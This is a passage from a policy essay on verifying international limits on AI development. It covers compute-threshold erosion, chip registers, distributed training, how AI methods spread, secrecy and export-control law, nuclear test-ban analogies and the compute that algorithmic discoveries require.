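Lower limits also bring more people under inspection. To keep pace with threefold yearly progress, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and about 2 after two. After three years, a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues consider even the initial limit hard to enforce. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, and they oppose monitoring those on moral grounds, even if it were feasible.

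A rule could instead depend on what a model can do, so that better methods would not outdate it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing it after training is too late to prevent its creation, and its owner may already have copied the weights. The draft therefore uses abilities as a second safeguard, allowing inspectors to halt an approved training run if the partly trained model shows worrying abilities.

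Such a test must also be run on the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe secure hardware that could show that the tested model is the one its owner uses, though they doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. They add that the science of testing models is at an early stage. Capability rules avoid the problem of drift, but they only help with models that inspectors know about.

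Counting every chip addresses the problem of hidden models more directly. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, where the supply chain is narrow, rather than search for secret data centres later. The MIRI draft would require states to update their registers at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and count broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. A complete register would show how much compute could be outside monitored sites, whatever methods people were using. Whoever keeps it would still need a value of g to decide how many missing chips were too many. Existing chips would be hard to register because many left the factory before anyone kept such records, and the draft allows just 120 days to find and consolidate all those in larger clusters.

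### Methods that change what inspectors can see

Some new methods save no compute but still make a limit harder to verify. Chips that train a model together normally exchange large amounts of data, so developers put them in one building with fast connections. Distributed training reduces or reorganises this traffic so that chips in separate places can work on the same model. In the formula g would be 1, but there would no longer be a large data centre for inspectors to find.

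In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe how governments could look for data centres from outside, using satellite images of heat, records of power use and customs data on chip imports. They note that estimates from power use may reveal only large violations, and that spreading the chips over several smaller sites would weaken such methods. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state that wanted to cheat would spread its chips in this way. They suggest that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor relatively small data centres too.

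The numbers are much smaller at the scale of the MIRI draft. At 40 per cent utilisation, 80 H100s can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a year, and they would fit into five unmonitored sites of sixteen chips each. Slow connections between the sites would reduce efficiency somewhat. The draft forbids this arrangement by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and it limits their total memory as well as their speed. But an inspector who visited any one of the five sites would still find a permitted number of chips.

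For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything outside. The outside link could carry text to and from users but not the data that chips must exchange in training. This is one of the few proposals that would let inspectors learn something about what chips are doing without access to code. Its weakness is that a new training method might need less data exchange than the limit's designers assumed.

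A developer can also get better results by using more compute after training, as with reasoning models, and that compute does not count towards a limit on training. A model trained lawfully, or before the agreement, could become more capable in use without adding to its training total. Scher and colleagues see reasoning models as an early sign that their focus on training may become inadequate, and say that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

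Counting chips would still help here, because running a large model for longer, or running many copies at once, takes more hardware. The owner of sixteen H100s could do little of this, but the owner of a declared data centre could do much more. Restrictions on outside connections would not prevent it, since they are meant to allow this kind of use. Inspectors would need to find out how heavily the owner was running a permitted model and for what purpose, which they could not learn from a register of chips.

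## How design knowledge and algorithms spread, and what secrecy law can do

The erosion formula uses the same g for every developer, as if new methods reached all of them immediately. In practice, some developers get a method months or years later, and this delay helps a verification regime. If a small developer always works with year-old methods, any limit aimed at it lasts a year longer. At g = 3, a one-year delay holds the developer back as much as losing two-thirds of its chips.

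How long the wait lasts depends on how the method spreads. Knowledge of nuclear weapons spread through publications, spies, trained people and a black market, and several countries worked out much of it for themselves. AI methods spread in similar ways, but usually faster and in most cases legally.

### Publication and rediscovery

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission, but a French team published anyway. He had more success the next year, when researchers at Columbia University withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists misjudged graphite and relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes Arvin Quist, a classification specialist, who thought the German programme might have gone very differently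 if its scientists had known the American result. The effect on the war is hard to judge because Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in about October 1941, according to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013).

AI researchers published many of their most important methods. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which account for most of the gain estimated by Gundlach and colleagues, both appeared in open papers by researchers at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, so rivals could learn them without espionage.

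The leading American companies have since become more guarded. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI omitted the model's size, design, data, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek explained the design and training of two models in some detail, in its reports on V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and let anyone download the weights. DeepSeek did not release its training data, which may matter more than the methods if Millidge is right about where progress comes from.

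R1 is also the best recent evidence on rediscovery. OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, and its training method. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, so rediscovery may not be the whole explanation. But Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar approach on the same day as DeepSeek.

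If both companies found the method largely by themselves, OpenAI's silence delayed them by only a few months. OpenAI had already revealed that such a model was possible. Better security would not have delayed them longer in that case, because they did not need to take anything from OpenAI.

### What spies could bring home

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union documents on the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union took four years to copy it, which Dennis notes is slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Soviet engineers had to build an entire nuclear industry and rediscover many of the practical processes the Americans had developed. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet programme, judged that it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On that estimate, spying saved the Soviet Union two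 or three years.

An AI company that steals a training method may already have the chips to use it, and could do so within weeks.

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved files about hardware. According to his indictment, Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, pasted the contents of company files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The US Department of Justice, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, put the total at thousands of pages. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Business Today (2026) reported that prosecutors said documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's large-scale computing platform.

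In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. The espionage counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found the evidence insufficient, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

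Ding left a trail because he wanted plans for a complicated system, and they ran to thousands of pages, too many to memorise. An engineer could pass on the trick of packing short texts into one slot without copying a file. Prosecutors mostly learn of thefts that leave evidence, so court records probably understate how often people take ideas.

### Skill that documents leave out

The Soviet experience is part of the evidence for a well-known argument that written secrets matter less than they seem to. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and personal contact and which documents do not fully convey. If governments stopped designing weapons and the last designers retired without training successors, much of this knowledge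 would disappear. The drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the work, and in that limited sense nuclear weapons could be "uninvented".

Dennis gives several examples of how hard such skill is to transfer. American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapon designer with sound judgement, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers. When Livermore opened as the second American weapons laboratory, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, though they were also trying unfamiliar designs. In 1982 China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two, but this help seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

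Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The Iraq Survey Group's account of the decline of Iraq's nuclear teams after 1991 fits this view.

But a state can recover lost skill. Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union all developed the skills they lacked, and Dennis himself concludes that missing tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. A state that started again after disarmament would also know that bombs work and would have better computers than the first designers had.

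Personal contact may also matter less than the theory suggests. Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs until his arrest in 1950, while the Soviet Union had mainly documents, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. Britain had started later and spent less, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal contact, but effort and material evidently mattered a great deal. The ten-year training period also applies to people who refined advanced weapons. A government satisfied with a crude weapon might need much less training, as the Nth Country Experiment suggested for the design stage.

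A third difficulty is that tacit knowledge can become explicit. *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008) objects that no permanent sharp line separates the two. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. A laboratory once depended on the one technician who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) suggests that AI may similarly lower the tacit barriers to designing and making nuclear weapons, but notes that specialised AI tools tend to appear only where an industry wants them.

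AI training has its own tacit knowledge. Engineers learn which settings make a large run unstable, which failures they can ignore and which promising ideas have already failed. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of the team that trained its OPT-175B language model. The logbook records dozens of restarts after hardware faults and other problems. A reader can learn from it, but would still struggle to recognise a new problem during a run.

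A lack of tacit knowledge probably slows AI developers less than it slowed bomb builders. Much of this knowledge ends up in code, which others can run without understanding every choice. A programmer can also discover a mistake in a small experiment within hours and try again the same day, whereas a weapon designer may wait years for a test. Few people have practised on very large training runs, however, because these are rare and expensive. A lack of tacit knowledge is therefore most likely to slow developers attempting large runs, which inspectors can already detect by the chips they use, and least likely to slow someone with a small hidden cluster.

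### People who change employers

States can acquire tacit knowledge by training or hiring people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for programmes to keep Soviet weapon scientists from selling their skills abroad. Dennis writes that at least one scientist apparently helped Iran anyway. In *Learning to build the bomb* (Physics Today, 2007), Alisa Carrigan asked where new nuclear states found their staff if they were not recruiting such people. Part of her answer was ordinary education. Some South African scientists and engineers, for example, learned enough to contribute to a weapons programme while training in the United States and Europe for peaceful work.

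Carrigan wanted rules to prevent the spread of this kind of knowledge. *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* replied that such rules would also have to cover books and journals, and would divide humanity into those who have the knowledge and those who do not yet have it.

AI companies openly compete for one another's staff. All eight Google researchers who introduced the transformer eventually left the company, and several founded AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. California, where many of the leading laboratories are headquartered, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

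Companies can still sue over trade secrets, but a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how much they must prove. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

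The amended suit focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. Judge Lin dismissed it in June and did not allow xAI to try again. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that she considered asking candidates about past projects a routine part of hiring. The ruling did not decide whether Li, whom xAI had sued separately, had taken anything.

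The law thus tries to separate an employer's secrets from an employee's general skill. This is fairly easy when the employee has stolen a file, but very hard when the secret is only in their memory. An engineer who knows that an idea failed at one company will not waste a month on it at the next, and can avoid it without ever mentioning the earlier experiment.

### Suppliers, customers and open weights

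Khan's network offered its customers a way around all this by selling equipment and instructions together. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used a complete weapons factory and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill involved. This fits Kemp's view that Libya could not run a research programme.

An AI customer needs far less skill. A company can sell access to its model without revealing the training method, but a competitor can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, recipients can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further.

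Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best models with downloadable weights took about four months to match the best closed models on its combined capability scale. US government evaluators found longer gaps for particular Chinese models. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, they placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

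None of these figures measures how fast a particular method spreads. An open developer may match a closed model by learning its method, finding another one, training on its answers or using more chips. It may also know the method from the start but lack the chips to use it fully. Release dates add noise because companies choose when to publish. A regime could use the four-month figure to estimate how soon an ability will become widely available, but not to test whether laboratories are keeping their secrets.

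### Information that is secret from birth

Governments have several legal tools for slowing the spread of technical knowledge. The table compares the main American ones.

| Legal tool | When secrecy begins | Would it cover a company's training method? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | As soon as the information exists | No, it covers only nuclear matters |
| Ordinary classification | When an official classifies the information | Only if the government owns or controls it |
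| Invention Secrecy Act | When officials issue an order on a patent application | Only if the company applies for a patent |
| Export controls | When the information falls into a controlled category | Possibly, if it is unpublished, but no general category covers training methods |
| Trade-secret law | When the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it | Yes, against theft but not against rediscovery |

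The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material to generate power, unless the government had declassified it. The 1954 version added weapon design by name and let private companies use some of the data under permits, so that they could build power stations. Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is secret without an official deciding to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Taken literally, the law applies even to a chemist with no government connections who works out a new enrichment process alone.

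The government tested this reading in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate, and said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government replied that public facts could become Restricted Data when someone put them together. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

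The government's case weakened when an investigator for the defence found a sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September, while an appeals court was considering the case, a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

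The suit ended there, so no higher court decided whether the government may stop private citizens from publishing nuclear information they worked out themselves. The judge's order was preliminary and carries little weight as a precedent. Supporters of born secrecy can say that a court once enforced it, though opponents can reply that the secret still came out within a year.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, including research outside government, but warns that any such scheme must satisfy the law. Congress would first have to define which research is secret. Nuclear weapon design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, whereas thousands of programmers use training methods like packing for harmless purposes. A definition broad enough to cover the next important advance in training would probably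 mean that many students already knew state secrets without realizing it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is more limited. If a defence agency finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, which keeps the application secret and bars the inventor from disclosing the invention. Each order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. Several thousand are in force. An AI company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, and a company that wants to hide a training method has little reason to apply, since a granted patent makes the invention public.

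### Export controls on technology

Export controls apply to information as well as goods. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A company may therefore need a licence before it shows a controlled process to one of its own foreign employees. Published information is generally exempt.

In the 1990s the government applied such controls to encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Lower courts held that the program was speech protected by the Constitution. The government relaxed the rules before a higher court settled the question, so the limits of the law remain uncertain here too.

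The first US export control aimed at advanced AI models in general covered their weights. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, companies needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that the control did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or code. The rule also exempted published weights, as well as any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published one. One large open release anywhere in the world could therefore have raised the threshold for everyone. Better methods would also have weakened the rule, as they weaken any fixed compute threshold.

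The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and a new one formally rescinded it with effect from 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed the control on weights. The new rule concentrates on chips and remote access to them. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s to companies with headquarters or a parent in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked data centres together, and that a centre that already has the chips may need permission if it starts providing such access.

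Between those two rules, the Commerce Department tried a broader control. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the government's position as novel because it treated a model itself as controlled technology and remote use as an export. Since 2009, the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export.

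The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which warns that it could treat another company's models the same way. In July, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions. By then, a customer of Anthropic had challenged the letter in court.

The episode shows that the government can quickly cut off access to a finished model that runs on a company's own servers. It could not do the same with a training method, because a foreign researcher who lost access in June still remembered what they had already learned. A strict rule on foreign staff might also lead such researchers to work for competitors abroad.

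### The arguments over guarding methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that laboratories should protect their training methods as national secrets. He expected the methods of the next few years to be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power, and thought that Chinese intelligence could easily steal them. He considered protecting methods more urgent at that point than protecting weights, because the models of 2024 would soon be obsolete but the ideas would carry over to their successors. He also argued that if the United States kept its lead, it would have time to slow down and deal with safety at the critical moment. He cited the graphite measurement as a secret that had made a difference.

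*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a related argument that depends less on national advantage. Secret methods might allow someone to train a powerful model with fewer resources or give it new abilities, so governments and developers may have to restrict what researchers publish. The paper says that the security of methods is probably more neglected than the security of weights, but it doesn't settle what anyone could do after a secret got out.

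The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that secrecy would gain much time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports his view that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak at about the same rate as they did from the wartime projects, and rivals would stay close behind. R1 supports his view, at least for methods that others can find once they know the result is possible. Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger for methods that are hard to guess and need large experiments to discover.

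Defenders of openness also dispute how much risk it adds. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies are skilled and a model fits on a portable drive. He thought closure would mostly deny the technology to universities, small firms and friendly countries, and leave power with a few companies, while openness would let many more people find and fix flaws. Meta also had commercial reasons to favor openness. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), asked critics to show how much risk open models add beyond that of other tools people already have, and found that existing studies mostly had not done so.

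Those arguments concern weights, but much of the reasoning also applies to methods. Outside scientists cannot check a company's claim that a new training method is safe if they do not know what the method is. The weak point in this reasoning is that a laboratory cannot withdraw a published method that turns out to be dangerous, though it can publish a secret one later if secrecy proves pointless. This favours delaying publication of the few methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability. It is not a reason to hide routine improvements, which competitors will probably find anyway.

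### What a rival can conclude from silence

Even successful secrecy gives a rival no assurance. Suppose an American laboratory has secretly found a method that cuts training compute tenfold. Chinese inspectors correctly count 10,000 chips in its data centre, but they cannot tell whether those chips can do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Even if the laboratory has discovered nothing, they may assume the worst and advise their government to catch up with an advantage that does not exist. American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese laboratory.

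The physicist Niels Bohr made a similar point about the bomb in a 1950 open letter to the United Nations. He argued that nations could not trust one another while each concealed its scientific work, and called for an open world in which they had full access to information about one another's activities. Governments did not accept this. They later built nuclear safeguards while keeping weapons information secret. Safeguards and secrecy coexisted fairly well because inspectors could weigh plutonium without learning how to design a bomb.

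An AI regime could keep the same separation as long as it only counted chips. Keeping it would be harder if inspectors had to examine code to judge what the chips were doing, or if a technical body needed to know the latest methods to set a threshold. In South Africa, the IAEA let only people cleared by nuclear-armed states see the weapon designs. This rule worked partly because those states already knew how to build bombs and gained little from the drawings. But an inspector from a rival AI power might learn a great deal from an hour with a laboratory's code. If the code counted as controlled technology, showing it to that inspector would itself be an export, so a treaty would have to allow disclosures that national law forbade.

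## Watching the experiments that new ideas need

Inspectors may be able to detect the experiments that test a new idea, even though the idea itself leaves nothing for them to find. Nuclear weapon designers learned by exploding their designs, and AI researchers learn by training models with and without a new method. If such experiments are large enough to detect, a regime that limits them also limits what people can learn, without anyone having to ask what they already know. Governments have tried this approach with nuclear weapons since 1963.

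### What a test ban keeps designers from finding out

Theory has limits in weapon design, as Livermore's staff learned when their first two tests failed. Under a test ban, designers can still put new ideas on paper, but they cannot confirm that an unfamiliar design works, and few governments would rely for their security on a weapon that might fail. A ban does less to stop simple designs. The United States had never tested the type of uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built its six devices without a confirmed test.

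The first test ban covered only tests that other countries could reliably detect. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also gave each side a chance to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, and designers went on learning from them for decades.

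The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network has four kinds of station. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air, and the fourth kind samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. When North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, with a yield below one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), more than twenty of the seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon.

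Governments had prepared for the network long before they agreed on the treaty. Daley recounts that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind it.

The remaining dispute is about tests too small to detect. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, and in many regions it can detect smaller ones. A state could try to hide a somewhat larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. Daley treats this effect, called decoupling, as real, but says its practical importance depends on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and leaks. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of decoupling and the consequences for a state caught using it.

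The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States reads it as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and a brief one inside a sealed vessel might be undetectable from outside the site. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of violating this standard. In February 2026 they said that China had carried out a small test in 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. Both countries deny the charges, and the network's data cannot settle them. Supporters of the treaty reply that a designer, especially an inexperienced one, learns much less from tests this small than from full ones.

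States that tested often before the ban can also keep learning without explosions. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Its laboratories now simulate weapons on supercomputers and check the results against records of past tests. They also run experiments on plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. France carried out its last tests in 1995 and 1996 partly to collect data for such simulations. A state that has never tested could write a simulation too, but would have no test records of its own to check it against.

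The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, although 187 states have signed it. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea announced any nuclear tests. In October 2025, President Trump said the United States would resume testing, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

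### From an idea to a full training run

An AI method also has to pass tests before a developer will rely on it. The engineer who thinks of packing several short texts into one slot first trains two small models on the same text, one with packing and one without, and compares their losses. If packing helps, she repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and plots loss against compute for each method to see whether the gain grows, holds steady or disappears as models get bigger. A company would risk the method in an expensive training run only after these tests, alongside dozens of other changes that might interfere with it.

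The table gives invented but realistic sizes for these stages, assuming H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The last column follows MIRI's estimates of which sites inspectors could find.

| Stage | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Could inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | None | None | No |
| Small experiment | 10¹⁸ | One chip for 42 minutes | No |
| Scaling test | 10²³ | 100 chips for a month | With difficulty |
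| Full training run | 10²⁶ | 29,000 chips for 100 days | Probably |

Whether a regime can slow the discovery of new methods depends on how far down this table a researcher must go to learn something useful.

### What past discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to measure this. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. He chose methods that developers had adopted, which avoids counting ideas that were cited but never proved useful.

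For each method, he added up the compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave it. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. A single H100 at 40 per cent of its rated speed could now do that in just over a day.

About half of the methods needed no more than 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can supply in under four days. Nine of these used a negligible amount of compute. Most of the nine rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so their inventors didn't need to train a model to check that it still learned as well. They did need to check that the new arrangement ran faster, which sometimes took a lot of hardware. Testing one of them, a method for spreading a model across chips, took the equivalent of about 480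 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods each of two kinds of cap would have ruled out. One limits the total operations a researcher may use in a given period, and the other limits the speed of the hardware a researcher may own. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the methods, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably do not slow rivals' research on methods much either.

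The result for hardware is weaker than the result for total operations. Only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure, and 13 or 14 of those, depending on rounding, are within the cap of eight H100s' worth of hardware. Nearly all the entries without a figure used more than 10²¹ FLOP. If all the missing figures were above the cap, the share within it would drop from about half to between 36 and 39 per cent.

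Under a regime like MIRI's draft treaty, however, the same data look worse for inspectors. All but one of the 36 methods each took less total compute than sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, can supply in a year. In practice, a researcher with sixteen chips could not properly test methods for training across large numbers of chips, but would also have little use for them.

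The draft's rule on individual training runs would catch even less. It requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, whereas Barnett's figures add up all the runs in a paper. A researcher could train a hundred models at 10²¹ FLOP each and learn a great deal from comparing them, without needing approval for any of them. To restrict experiments, a regime would have to count a researcher's total compute over time, as Barnett's first kind of cap does.

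Barnett lists several reasons why his figures may be too low. Papers seldom mention the failed experiments that came before the successful ones. Later researchers often use more compute to confirm a method at larger scale than its inventors used to find it. The sample also leaves out the secret methods of closed laboratories and everything after pre-training. On the other hand, the researchers had no strong reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need little compute to test.

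Among methods that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the total has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues to 2028, the median new method of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But the trend measures the compute researchers used, which may have grown only because their employers bought more chips.

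A count of methods gives each one equal weight, though they differ in value. The two that account for most of the gain estimated by Gundlach and colleagues required very different amounts of compute. The transformer needed almost none by today's standards, while the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 10²³ FLOP, or eight H100s running for a year. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the transformer, the more important of the two.

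### Ideas that stop working at scale

The inventors of the transformer could show that it worked in small translation models, but not how well it would work with a million times more compute, which a developer would want to know before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the experience of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, that many ideas look good in small experiments and then scale poorly. A small experiment can also miss a method that helps only in large models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains depend on scale.

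Scher therefore treats small and large experiments separately. He calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable", because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. Researchers who want to confirm their ideas at larger scale need more chips, which makes their experiments easier to detect.

Leading companies use a lot of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. This suggests that a full research programme leaves a much larger physical trace than the papers in Barnett's sample that used the least compute. But the companies may not have needed all those experiments,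 because a company with plenty of chips has little reason to run fewer.

Nobody has published a systematic count of how many promising methods fail at each larger size, though it would matter a great deal to a regime. If nine in ten methods that work at 10²⁰ FLOP also worked at 10²⁶, a hidden team could skip the visible tests and accept an occasional failure. If only one in ten did, the team would probably waste its first large run.

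### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A state that cannot run many experiments might try to choose them better. More researchers could study each result more closely, design sharper tests and drop weak ideas before spending compute on them. Economists describe how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for total research effort E is

E = [γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

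Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and adding researchers can keep raising E even if K is fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed K caps E no matter how many researchers there are.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, they could presumably substitute one for the other. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

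But larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which K is the number of experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its biggest models. Computation had become cheaper per unit, but the biggest models grew so fast that an experiment of that size had become more expensive. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

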